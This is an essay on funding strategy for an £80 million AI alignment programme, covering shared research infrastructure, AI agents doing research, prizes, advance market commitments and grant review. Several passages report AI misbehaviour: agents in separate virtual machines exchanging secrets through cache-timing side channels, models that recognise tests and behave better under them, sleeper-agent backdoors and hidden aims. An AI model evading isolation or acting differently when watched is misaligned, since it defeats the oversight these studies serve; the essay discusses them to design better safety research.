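Biologists have also learned that research materials need looking after. In the 1970s they discovered that HeLa, an unusually vigorous line of human cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other cell lines, casting doubt on years of cancer research. Biological resource centres exist partly to prevent this. They store cells and microbes, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to any qualified scientist.

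Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured how much it helps to keep research materials in a shared centre. Centres tend to collect important materials, which would attract citations anyway. Furman and Stern therefore studied three collections that moved to a large American centre for reasons unrelated to their importance, such as a scientist changing jobs or a host institute running short of money. They matched 108 articles about the materials with 108 similar articles and compared citations before and after the move.

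Moving materials to the centre raised citations of the associated articles by between 57% and 135%, depending on the method of calculation. The effect grew from about 40% soon after the materials became available from the centre to more than 125% ten years later, even though most research is gradually forgotten over that time. The gain was larger for articles in less prestigious journals, which fits the idea that scientists valued the centre's checking of the materials as well as its supply of them. It was also larger for articles with a middling number of early citations than for the most cited ones, so a centre that kept only materials from the most cited articles would miss much of the benefit.

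Furman and Stern then roughly compared the cost per citation of adding materials to the collection with that of funding new research. They assumed that adding a material cost $10,000, the top of the range in a survey. New research at a leading biology department cost about $2,900 per citation, while adding an existing material cost between a third and less than a tenth of that per citation. Citations are a crude measure of value, and a collection can only hold what earlier grants have produced, so the comparison supports spending a little more on upkeep rather than replacing research grants.

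Alignment researchers produce plenty of material that deserves similar care. A doctoral student might train twenty models with hidden flaws, write a paper about them and leave for a job, and then nobody can find the files. Alignment tests can also be contaminated. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers. A small library could keep the models and their documentation, confirm that each planted flaw still appears, and keep some tests unpublished. Three staff and storage might cost £500,000 a year, which over three years is less than 2% of the £80 million.

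### Satellite images and the right to share

Data can be shared in the same way as mice and cells. The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. Between 1985 and 1995, a private company ran the programme, charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing them. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

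Clouds and technical faults had left the satellites with many good pictures of some places and few of others. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, used this difference to study the effect of better access, which should be largest where there were more pictures to use. After 1995, publications about well-covered places grew about threefold relative to the rest, and highly cited publications about sixfold. Both started from a very low base, since the average place had only 0.15 publications a year.

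Researchers who were new to Landsat data also used it differently. They introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 from established users. Even after adjusting for the larger number of papers they wrote, they were 15% more likely to study a new place. Their papers each contained about 2.5 words that had not appeared in earlier Landsat abstracts, compared with 1.7 for established users. One group of new terms concerned a disease spread by freshwater snails in China, which Western scientists might never have thought to study from space. Nagaraj and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, so the evidence that access widened the range of topics is weaker than the evidence that it increased the amount of research.

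The price fell by less than half, so permission to share probably explains a good part of the effect, although the study can't separate the two. Requiring grantees to permit sharing would add little to the cost of an alignment grant. A team that spends £200,000 recording how AI agents behave over long tasks could let others copy the records, unless they contain something dangerous. But these records will lose value faster than satellite images, because a record of a two-year-old model may reveal little about its successors, whereas a 1985 picture of a forest is still useful for studying deforestation.

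In all these cases, scientists already knew what they wanted to do with the input and lacked only money, permission or a reliable supply. The same is true in parts of alignment, such as when an interpretability researcher can't inspect a frontier model's internals. But easier access to inputs will help much less where researchers lack ideas. The wider range of research also had limits that fit Hausmann and Rodrik's argument, since free mice open up many new topics, but only for people who study mice.

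### What alignment researchers can use now

Public computing programmes are the largest source of shared inputs, though they serve every science. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips, and researchers can apply for time on it. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives academics computing time and other resources from federal agencies and companies. Isambard-AI cost nearly three times the £80 million the funder has to spend, so the funder should consider buying computing time rather than a machine.

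The National Deep Inference Fabric is closer to alignment. It began with $9 million (about £6.7 million) from the National Science Foundation and is based at Northeastern University in Boston. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the numbers inside a large model as it runs. The service runs the program on its own hardware and sends back the results, so a university group can study a model far too large for its own computers. It works only with models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It helps interpretability a great deal, but does not let outsiders examine the closed models that may matter most.

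The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free software for building and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. Before tools like this, each team wrote its own code to give a model a task, record its actions and score the result. Shared code saves that effort and makes it easier for one group to rerun another's test. Nobody knows exactly how many people use Inspect, since anyone can download it, but outside evaluators have adopted it, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Other funders have little reason to build a rival, though they could usefully pay for new tests or maintenance.

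Fellowships supply people rather than equipment. The MATS programme pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months and provides a stipend and computing budget. It has trained more than 400 people since late 2021. Nagaraj and colleagues cite research suggesting that access to a research input may not lead to publications unless scientists also have the experience and resources to use it, so fellowships and computing time may be more useful when provided together.

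Newer programmes, including the Alignment Project and AI Forge, often offer computing power or model access alongside grants. This saves researchers from applying for each separately, but the conditions can be selective.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for training such models further. The company lists several topics, including safeguards that survive tampering, and welcomes others. But the credits are useful only to applicants who want to train a model, so they don't help a learning theorist with no experiment in mind.

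Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, with computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to projects that make progress mainly by using AI and to people who will work in one of the offices. It considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. These criteria are reasonable given Foresight's view that much of the value comes from researchers meeting each other, but they still favour a way of working and two cities, which a list of funded topics wouldn't reveal.

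### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now do much of the work that shared infrastructure used to support, which changes what a funder should buy. In October 2026, for example, Resolution reported that its agents had translated the proof of a major theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Heisuke Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964. It concerns singularities, the points where a shape has a sharp corner or crosses itself. A figure of eight crosses itself, but it can be the shadow of a smooth loop of wire that doesn't. Hironaka showed that a very large class of shapes with singularities can come from smooth shapes in a similar way. Singular learning theory relies on this result because the sets of parameters that let a neural network fit its data equally well are full of singularities.

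Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a Resolution researcher first worked with AI agents on a short plan and a 112-page version that broke the proof into small steps. One agent then managed the rest, assigning others to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the project was on track. The work took about a week and produced roughly 600,000 lines of code. The AI services cost an estimated $135,000 (about £101,000), less than a quarter of the Alignment Project's average grant. The estimate excludes the researcher's salary and the earlier projects used to develop the agents' instructions, and the agents were following a known proof rather than discovering one.

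The example contradicts part of the earlier table. Theorists used to have little use for computing power, but a theorist directing a team of AI agents could now spend more on computing in a week than many experimental groups do in a year. Funding for computing is therefore more neutral between theory and experiment than it was, provided that theorists can spend it on agents. A grant of time on a particular supercomputer may not allow that, because the best agents often run only on their developers' own machines.

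Experiments need fewer people too. Clark also describes a coding model that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil built from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. He estimates that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. Labour has become much cheaper, but the computing for this one model would still have cost up to £7.5 million, nearly a tenth of the £80 million budget.

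Shared computers carry a new risk when the researchers are AI agents. OpenAI asked agents running on the same physical computers, in separate virtual machines meant to isolate them, to exchange secrets without a network connection. Clark reports that the agents succeeded by varying how quickly data loaded from the processor's memory cache and timing the differences. A public cluster that runs agents for forty teams would need much stronger separation than one that runs ordinary programs. Any comparison between one shared facility and several smaller ones should include the cost of that separation.

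### When judgement is the scarce input

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, helps to show where automation will leave shortages. He separates the work into these types:

- Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to measure.
- Conceptual research means working out what alignment should aim for and how anyone could measure it.
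- Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take over empirical alignment research first, because it needs nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. Labs are already automating that capabilities research, so he sees little need for anyone else to speed this up. By the additionality test, a funder should leave general tools for automated experiments to the labs. Conceptual research is harder to automate because of "the lack of verifiable signal about what constitutes progress". He counts benchmark design as conceptual, although people usually consider it part of experimental work.

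Suppose an experiment costs £8,000 to run, plus £2,000 for a senior researcher's time to choose it and interpret the result. Agents then cut the running cost to £500, but the researcher's time still costs £2,000. The table shows how many experiments £1 million buys and what happens if the funder halves one of the costs.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments for £1 million | 100 | 400 |
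| If running costs fall by half | 167 | 444 |
| If judgement costs fall by half | 111 | 667 |

In this example, a funder does far more good by reducing the cost of running experiments before automation, and by reducing the cost of judgement afterwards. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that senior researchers can keep up. Four hundred experiments need four times as much of their time as one hundred, and the field may not have enough senior researchers at any price.

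Judgement is also harder to replace than it looks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and co-authors warn that AI agents could produce misleading evidence of safety without intending to deceive. Human reviewers will miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. If agents produce 1,000 findings a month, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, ten wrong findings still get through. Later work will probably expose most of these if they are unrelated, but if they all come from the same blind spot in the same model, they may appear to confirm one another.

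A bad measure also becomes more dangerous, because agents can improve a score so quickly. A benchmark that was harmless when three students worked on it could mislead a whole field once thousands of agents do. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Optimizing hard for the best available measure could then give worse results than following a sensible process without optimizing for the score.

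Automation makes good measures, hidden tests and independent checking more valuable, along with people who can tell an important result from an impressive one. Access to the internals of closed models remains scarce, since AI agents can't examine a model that a lab won't share. Routine test software and proof-writing skills are becoming less scarce. Funders might also pay to make conceptual research easier to automate. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting examples of good conceptual work to train models on, and building tests of whether a model can do such work. He thinks this is probably worth doing, but warns that the same abilities could contribute to dangerous technologies.

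### Buying inputs for an £80 million programme

The funder could start by asking each research team separately what it lacks. Hausmann and Rodrik advise governments not to make firms agree on a single list of requests, because the list will cover their common needs and omit the specific things that each values most. If forty alignment teams had to agree on one purchase, they would probably choose computing power. Asked separately, a learning theory group might request six months with a particular mathematician, and an oversight group might request fifty biologists to judge debates. Hausmann and Rodrik also recommend publishing the requests and having someone independent assess them, which makes it harder to pass off a private benefit as a public one.

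For most teams, a flexible budget would be better than a fixed allocation of chips. The funder could give each team credits to spend on computing, AI agents or expert reviewers, and return unused credits to the pool. This wouldn't be perfectly neutral, because some research directions can use credits better than others, but theorists and experimentalists could both benefit. Teams also wouldn't have to wait a long time for a facility whose chips might be out of date when it opened.

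The funder might put £10 million of its £80 million into credits and £5 million into things that no single team will pay for. The £5 million could cover the library of models and datasets, a set of hidden tests, and a small group that repeats important results using a different developer's AI. After a year, the funder should check who has used the credits. If interpretability teams have spent £4 million of them, it should add £4 million to its total for interpretability before deciding which direction to fund next.

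## Funding a goal instead of a method

Credits and shared tools help researchers whether or not their work succeeds. The £80 million funder could instead name a result and pay for progress towards it by any method. It could then know less about which research direction is best, but it would need a clearer idea of what success looks like. Nobody can yet describe success in alignment as a whole precisely enough for this. Some smaller goals are clear enough to fund, though they cover only part of the problem.

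### What makes a good mission

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of mission-oriented funding. She set out her approach for the European Commission in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (Mazzucato, 2018). She defines a mission as narrower than a broad challenge and wider than a single project. For example, "a plastic-free ocean" is a mission within the challenge of protecting the seas. Its projects might include new packaging materials, machines that collect waste, and research on how to get people to recycle.

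Mazzucato gives five criteria for a good mission:

1. It matters to a large part of the public and inspires them.
2. It has a specific target and a deadline, so that people can say definitely whether it has succeeded.
3. It is ambitious, but feasible within the time, at least in theory.
4. It draws in several disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation.
5. More than one technology could achieve it.

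She would pay out the money as projects reach milestones, move it away from projects that don't help, and end a mission that clearly can't be achieved.

Alignment easily meets the criteria on importance, range of disciplines and variety of methods, but people disagree about whether it is feasible. It fails the criterion on targets because, although a goal like "Align superintelligence by 2032" has a deadline, nobody could say definitely in 2032 whether it had been met.

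### The Moon landing and the war on cancer

In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion that year to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices, according to a draft of *Moonshot* by Kantor and Whalley (2023). At the peak, NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people. Hundreds of millions of people watched the landing on television in July 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted that it had happened, despite having strong reasons to dispute it.

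Two years later President Nixon called for conquering cancer with the same kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". But cancer is hundreds of diseases, and the single goal soon became many. Doctors learned to cure most children with leukaemia, but pancreatic cancer remained almost as deadly as before. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The effort failed to meet Nixon's goal, but much of the money was probably well spent.

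Politicians and patients' groups wanted the National Institutes of Health to look directly for treatments, while many scientists thought it should first fund basic research on how cells work. NASA's engineers argued about routes to the Moon, but nobody had to ask whether they should study something else first.

Alignment looks more like curing cancer than landing on the Moon, because solving one part of the problem can leave others unsolved. A model might learn to answer honestly but still resist correction, or behave well alone and badly among other agents. Cancer researchers can at least count deaths every year, but alignment researchers have no such count for the failures that worry them most, which involve systems nobody has built yet. Chris Olah's comparison with Apollo was about how difficult alignment might be, and a problem that difficult may not have as clear an end point.

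### Why critics distrust the Apollo model

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, warned against using Apollo or the Manhattan Project as a model for problems such as climate change. In both programmes the government paid for the technology and was also its user, so the job was done once engineers had built what it wanted. Work on problems like climate change has no single customer and no clear end. Many companies and households must decide whether to adopt a new technology, often against opposition from those who profit from the old one.

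These criticisms partly apply to alignment. A government that pays for a new training method can't make frontier labs use it without a law. But there are only a few such labs, so persuading them may be easier than persuading every household to replace its boiler. The lack of an end point is harder to deal with, because alignment has to be reassessed for each more capable model.

Foray and colleagues don't reject missions altogether. They recommend stable long-term funding, competition between approaches and wide sharing of results. They also warn that powerful users can take over a programme and steer it towards small improvements in what they already do. Frontier labs could do this to an alignment mission.

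*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) introduces a book of essays that mostly argue against missions. One chapter examined 49 missions around the world. Only 51% had a deadline, and some goals were as vague as "Establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape". The people who started the missions called a third of them successful, but none of the 49 had an evaluation that compared costs with benefits. Almost nobody had tried to find out whether the missions worked, so these findings don't show that they failed.

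Even a clear target isn't enough. In 2010 the American government set out to end several kinds of homelessness within five or ten years. By 2022 it had doubled the budget to $7.9 billion a year, but the number of homeless people had hardly changed. Officials continued even though the target made the failure easy to see.

### What Apollo did for the economy

Supporters of missions often point to their side benefits. Mazzucato argues that a mission that misses its goal can still count as at least a partial success if other industries gain enough from the research. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in the published version of *Moonshot*, looked for such gains from the space race.

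NASA sought out firms that already had useful technology, and those firms might have grown without its money. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties were already doing that kind of work. This let them identify where NASA money was likely to go without relying on NASA's own choices. They compared these industries with others between 1947 and 1992.

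In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the space industries' gains in employment, output and capital at 35% to 50%. But other industries in the same county gained little, as did neighbouring counties. Firms grew without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s. According to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

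The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties, so it would miss benefits such as better weather forecasts. It also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories. Kantor explains the result by suggesting that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas, whereas basic science might spread further. That fits the research on medical grants, where funding for one disease often led to patents for others.

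Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. A funder should therefore be wary of an alignment goal that seems worthwhile only for its hoped-for side effects, especially since some of those effects might make AI more capable without making it safer.

### Prizes

Most missions still pay researchers in advance, whereas a prize pays only whoever solves a stated problem first, or best by a deadline. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for example, went to the first private team to build a spacecraft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres and fly it twice within two weeks. The sponsor didn't have to guess which team was best or how much the work would cost.

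Teams spent more than $100 million trying to win the prize, according to Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes. The prize may not have caused all of this spending, because some of the teams might have built spacecraft anyway. Challenge Works acknowledges that there is little good evidence on how much work prizes prompt that would not have happened otherwise. Competing teams may also keep their findings secret and repeat each other's mistakes.

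A prize for reaching a fixed target needs very precise rules. A contest with a deadline can have vaguer ones, because the judges only have to compare the entries, but the best entry may still be poor. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a long desert course, and no car got further than about eight miles. DARPA kept the money and held the race again the next year, when five cars finished.

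Organisers can also choose the wrong test. Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* describes a $30 million prize that American electricity companies offered in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds, but to collect most of the money it had to sell 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. It sold too few, probably because they cost too much, and never received the prize. The sales condition saved the sponsors from paying for a refrigerator customers didn't want.

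Changing the rules halfway through also has drawbacks. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied a $10 million prize for highly efficient cars, whose organisers revised the winning criteria several times. Challenge Works warns that entrants may leave if they think judging has become subjective, but that rigid rules can't allow for unexpected discoveries. In alignment, where researchers are still arguing about definitions, a funder would probably have to decide within months whether to change the rules.

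### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that companies don't yet make in large enough amounts. Economists proposed it for vaccines against diseases that mainly affect poor countries. A company has to spend heavily on research and a factory before it can sell a vaccine, and buyers can then push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. The company foresees this and doesn't invest. A binding promise of a higher price can persuade it to invest, and in return the company agrees to limit what it charges later.

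Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the best-known case, which they review in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return they received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the capacity they promised, as an extra payment on their early doses. A company that promised 30 million of the about 200 million doses poor countries needed each year would get 15%, or $225 million.

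Tying the money to capacity was important because if the fund had only added a fixed amount to the price of each dose, a company could have built a small factory and collected the whole sum slowly.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased their supply. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine and receiving enough doses to protect 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved.

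They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The same organisation bought that vaccine for poor countries over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's rate, about 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The two vaccines differed in other ways too, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference in coverage.

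The pneumococcal commitment is weak evidence that such promises produce new inventions. A vaccine suited to richer countries was already on sale, and others suited to poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the money mostly paid for factories and lower prices. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready. Operation Warp Speed also bought vaccines in advance, but it paid for research and trials as well. A method for aligning superintelligence is much further from being ready than any of these vaccines were.

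### Testing alignment against the requirements

Prizes and advance commitments need a test written beforehand, a buyer who can check the result, and researchers who can fund their own work until the payout.

| Requirement | Ansari X Prize | Pneumococcal vaccine | Alignment as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test written in advance | Two flights to 100 km within two weeks | Technical standards for the vaccine and a maximum price | No agreed measure |
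| A buyer who can check | Observers could track the flights | Experts could examine clinical trials | Testers may be unable to judge the work, and a model may notice the test |
| Researchers who can wait for payment | Teams with wealthy backers | Large drug companies | Frontier labs can, but most universities and nonprofits can't |

The British government is already funding research on AI models that detect when they are being tested. With a grant from the Alignment Project, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany has five researchers working on the problem full-time for two years. Developers and outside testers have seen models generate statements that they might be in a test. A model may also detect signs of a test without mentioning them, which makes the problem hard to measure.

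A prize could make this worse. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of tests, because it often recognises the tests. One team halves both rates, to 5% and 0.5%. Another team's training accidentally makes the model better at recognising tests, so the rates become 10% and 0.1%. The second team wins any prize based on the tests, although its model does harm twice as often in ordinary tasks. Large rewards and many entrants would make such a result more likely, even if nobody cheated.

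Hidden and more realistic tests would help, and researchers may learn to find signs in a model's internals that it has classified a situation as a likely test. But a funder would be relying on methods that alignment researchers are still developing.

Payment on results also favours the labs. If a university team needs £1.5 million for three years' work and has a 10% chance of winning, the prize must be £15 million for the attempt to break even on average. Even then, the university would lose its £1.5 million nine times out of ten. A frontier lab could easily take that risk, and it might win with work it was going to do anyway. The funder can reduce the problem with entry grants. For its 2007 driverless car contest, DARPA gave eleven teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles.

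An advance commitment would also need a different buyer. The funder might promise to pay most of the cost of the first 200 safety audits that use a new tool, once the tool has passed an independent test. With vaccines, each country pays part of the price, which shows that people want the product. A payment from the audited lab would be weaker evidence of this, because the lab might prefer a tool that finds nothing, so a government that needed the audits for its own decisions would be a better customer.

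### Goals small enough to check

Some parts of alignment have results that an outsider can check. Machine-checked proofs about software are the clearest example. A funder could ask for a program that runs AI agents, along with a proof that the agents can reach the internet only through one monitored connection. A proof checker can accept or reject the proof regardless of who wrote it. ARIA's verified firewall is a goal of this kind.

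But a proof about network connections would not cover other channels, such as the memory cache that OpenAI's agents used to exchange secrets. The funder therefore needs experts to look for gaps in the specification before offering any money, and should pay people who find them.

A stated mathematical problem can work in much the same way. The funder could offer a reward for a proof that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can beat a dishonest one who hides an error in a very long argument. The amount is hard to set because Resolution's week-long translation of a major proof suggests that costs are falling fast, and a £1 million prize that looks modest today may soon be far too generous. The funder could start at £50,000 and raise the offer every month until somebody claims it. Teams might wait for a bigger reward, but they would risk a rival claiming it first.

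The third kind of goal is to find faults that somebody else has planted. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, points to a proposal for a large exercise, led by the US Department of Defense, to prevent AI "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until something triggers them. Some teams would attack and others would defend. An alignment funder could run a smaller contest of this kind, keeping the planted faults secret from the teams looking for them.

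The rules must count false alarms, because a tool that flags every model would catch every fault and be useless. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a planted fault. If a tool flags 9 of those 10 but also flags 45 of the 90 clean models, only one in six of its warnings is right.

### Alignment prizes so far

Researchers have already run a few small contests, with mixed results. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked for ways to make a model's answers reflect the information it contains, even when people can't check them. It received 197 proposals, and judges tested each one by looking for a situation in which it would fail. The contest paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but no proposal solved the problem.

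The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers gave eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes. Google researchers soon tested the eleven winning tasks on larger models. As model size increased, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then recovered. The goal was easy to check, but many of the results did not hold for larger models.

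A 2023 contest on hidden triggers came closer to a test with planted faults. The organisers trained language models to produce specific texts in response to secret phrases, and entrants had to recover the phrases. The entrants found other phrases that produced the texts almost every time, but the best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted ones, roughly what they would have got by guessing similar sentences. If the organisers hadn't known the planted phrases, they might have thought the entrants had solved the problem.

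Anthropic ran a more encouraging test in 2025, though it wasn't a prize. It gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find that aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A contest that denied entrants access to the internals and training data would therefore exclude some of the most promising methods.

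None of these exercises measured what the entrants would have done otherwise, so they say little about additionality.

### What such goals leave out

Small goals suit work whose result a funder can define in advance. A funder can't easily offer a prize for a better definition of alignment, or for a question nobody has thought of. Researchers who need prize money may drop such work, so relying heavily on prizes would worsen the shortage of conceptual research. It is also uncertain whether faults planted for a contest resemble natural ones.

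Williams distinguishes prizes for stated problems from prizes such as the Nobel, which reward work that nobody specified in advance. A funder could use the second kind for conceptual research by waiting two or three years and then rewarding ideas that other teams had found useful. The judges would still need good taste, and researchers would need another income until the prizes were awarded.

The £80 million funder might set aside £5 million for goals. It could spend £3 million on a contest to find deliberately planted faults, including £1 million in entry grants, and £2 million on proofs and mathematical problems. This would let it try several goals without making the rest of the programme depend on them. If nobody wins the contest, the funder can put the unspent prize money back into grants, and it will know which methods can't yet find planted faults.

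## Deciding who chooses and when to stop

Grants need judgement from start to finish, whereas almost anyone can apply the rules of a prize once they have been carefully written. Most of the £80 million will go out as grants, so somebody has to choose between proposals and later decide which projects to end. Expert panels are reasonably good at rejecting weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones, and they tend to mark down unusual ideas. Alternatives to panels look promising but have been tested much less. Deciding when to stop a project is harder than choosing one, because a project with no results after a year may be failing or just slow.

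### What review panels can tell a funder

Most public funders rank proposals by experts' scores. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well this works on more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants and university so that panels got no credit for recognising famous names. They found that reviewers had learned something from reading the proposals. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, which gives their main results, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

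The scores were much less useful for telling which of the good proposals were best. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but included only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, since the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. If the NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant that belonged in the more heavily cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the NIH chose at random. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

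Both findings can be true because results vary so much. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of that average is about 44 citations. A difference that size matters across thousands of grants but is almost no help in comparing any two of them.

Panels also have a bias against new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. A draft of the study calculated that a belief that novel projects were less likely to work could explain only a minority of this penalty. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which slightly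 eases the concern that reviewers favour their own subject.

Panels are probably worse at judging proposals in alignment than in medicine. Biologists mostly agree on what a good result looks like, while alignment researchers disagree about whether whole directions are worth pursuing. A panel can still catch a proposal with an unworkable method or budget. The funder should use panels to screen out such proposals, and put little weight on whether a proposal ranked eighth or eighteenth.

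### Lotteries, single directors and regrantors

If panels can't rank good proposals, a funder could follow Fang and colleagues' suggestion: reviewers pick out the top 20%, and the agency then awards the money at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery costs little to run, and lobbying can't affect the draw, though it can still affect who gets into it.

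A plain lottery would suit alignment badly because it might pick twelve projects that share one assumption. The funder could avoid this by holding a separate draw for each assumption. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted applications and could have skipped most of its final review by drawing lots. However, the evidence for lotteries is indirect, since it shows that ranking works badly but doesn't show that projects chosen by lot do well.

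ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, takes nearly the opposite approach and lets one programme director choose. Outside experts still score every proposal, and *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares their scores with directors' choices for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. About half of the projects that directors chose would not have been funded if the agency had gone by scores alone. Directors did give the reviews some weight, since the figure would have been nearer 69% if they had ignored them.

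ARPA-E's directors particularly liked proposals that split the reviewers. A very high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a very low score from another did it little harm. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, but the directors would tend to choose the first, while a panel that wants consensus would choose the second.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. This is encouraging, but it shows only that discretion did no visible harm, not that directors can pick winners. The evidence is limited to 165 finished projects over a few years, and nobody can know how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have done. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

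A single director can also make the same mistake in every project. ARPA-E appoints directors for three years with no prospect of a career at the agency, and their colleagues criticise each new programme before it starts. An alignment funder would need similar checks, because a director who firmly believes in interpretability could, without noticing, spend the whole budget on projects that share one assumption.

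Regranting spreads this risk. The funder might give ten researchers £500,000 each to pass on to projects of their choice. Donors to AI safety have tried this for several years, partly through a nonprofit called Manifund. A regrantor can act in days and back somebody too new to write a convincing proposal. But people mostly fund people they know. No study seems to have compared regrantors' choices with a panel's. The ten regrantors' grants will probably be more varied than a panel's if they hold different views about which assumptions are true, but if they all come from the same two offices, the funder is in effect relying on a single director's judgment.

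### Funding people for longer

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He took the money and spent nearly all his effort on the third project. It worked within four years, and in 2007 it won him a share of a Nobel Prize. If it had failed, he would have lost his funding.

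Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether a more patient funder gets more work of this kind. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a rich American charity, funds selected biologists for five years and usually renews them at least once. They can change topics freely. The first review is lenient, the second is much stricter, and anyone who loses support gets two more years of funding to wind down. By contrast, an NIH grant typically funds a specified project for three to five years and is hard to renew if the project fails.

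HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than similar NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before. Having both more hits and more flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, and it also gives them more money and prestige, so patience may not explain the whole difference. But the flops are evidence against the simplest alternative, that HHMI just picked people who were about to do well anyway.

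A funder with a three-year budget can't promise five years of funding, but it could pay ten people £200,000 a year for three years, which costs £6 million, and let them change direction without asking. This would suit theorists and people doing conceptual work, whose best ideas are hard to describe in a proposal. It wouldn't help newcomers much, because a funder that backs people needs a track record to judge them by.

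### Who has influence over alignment money

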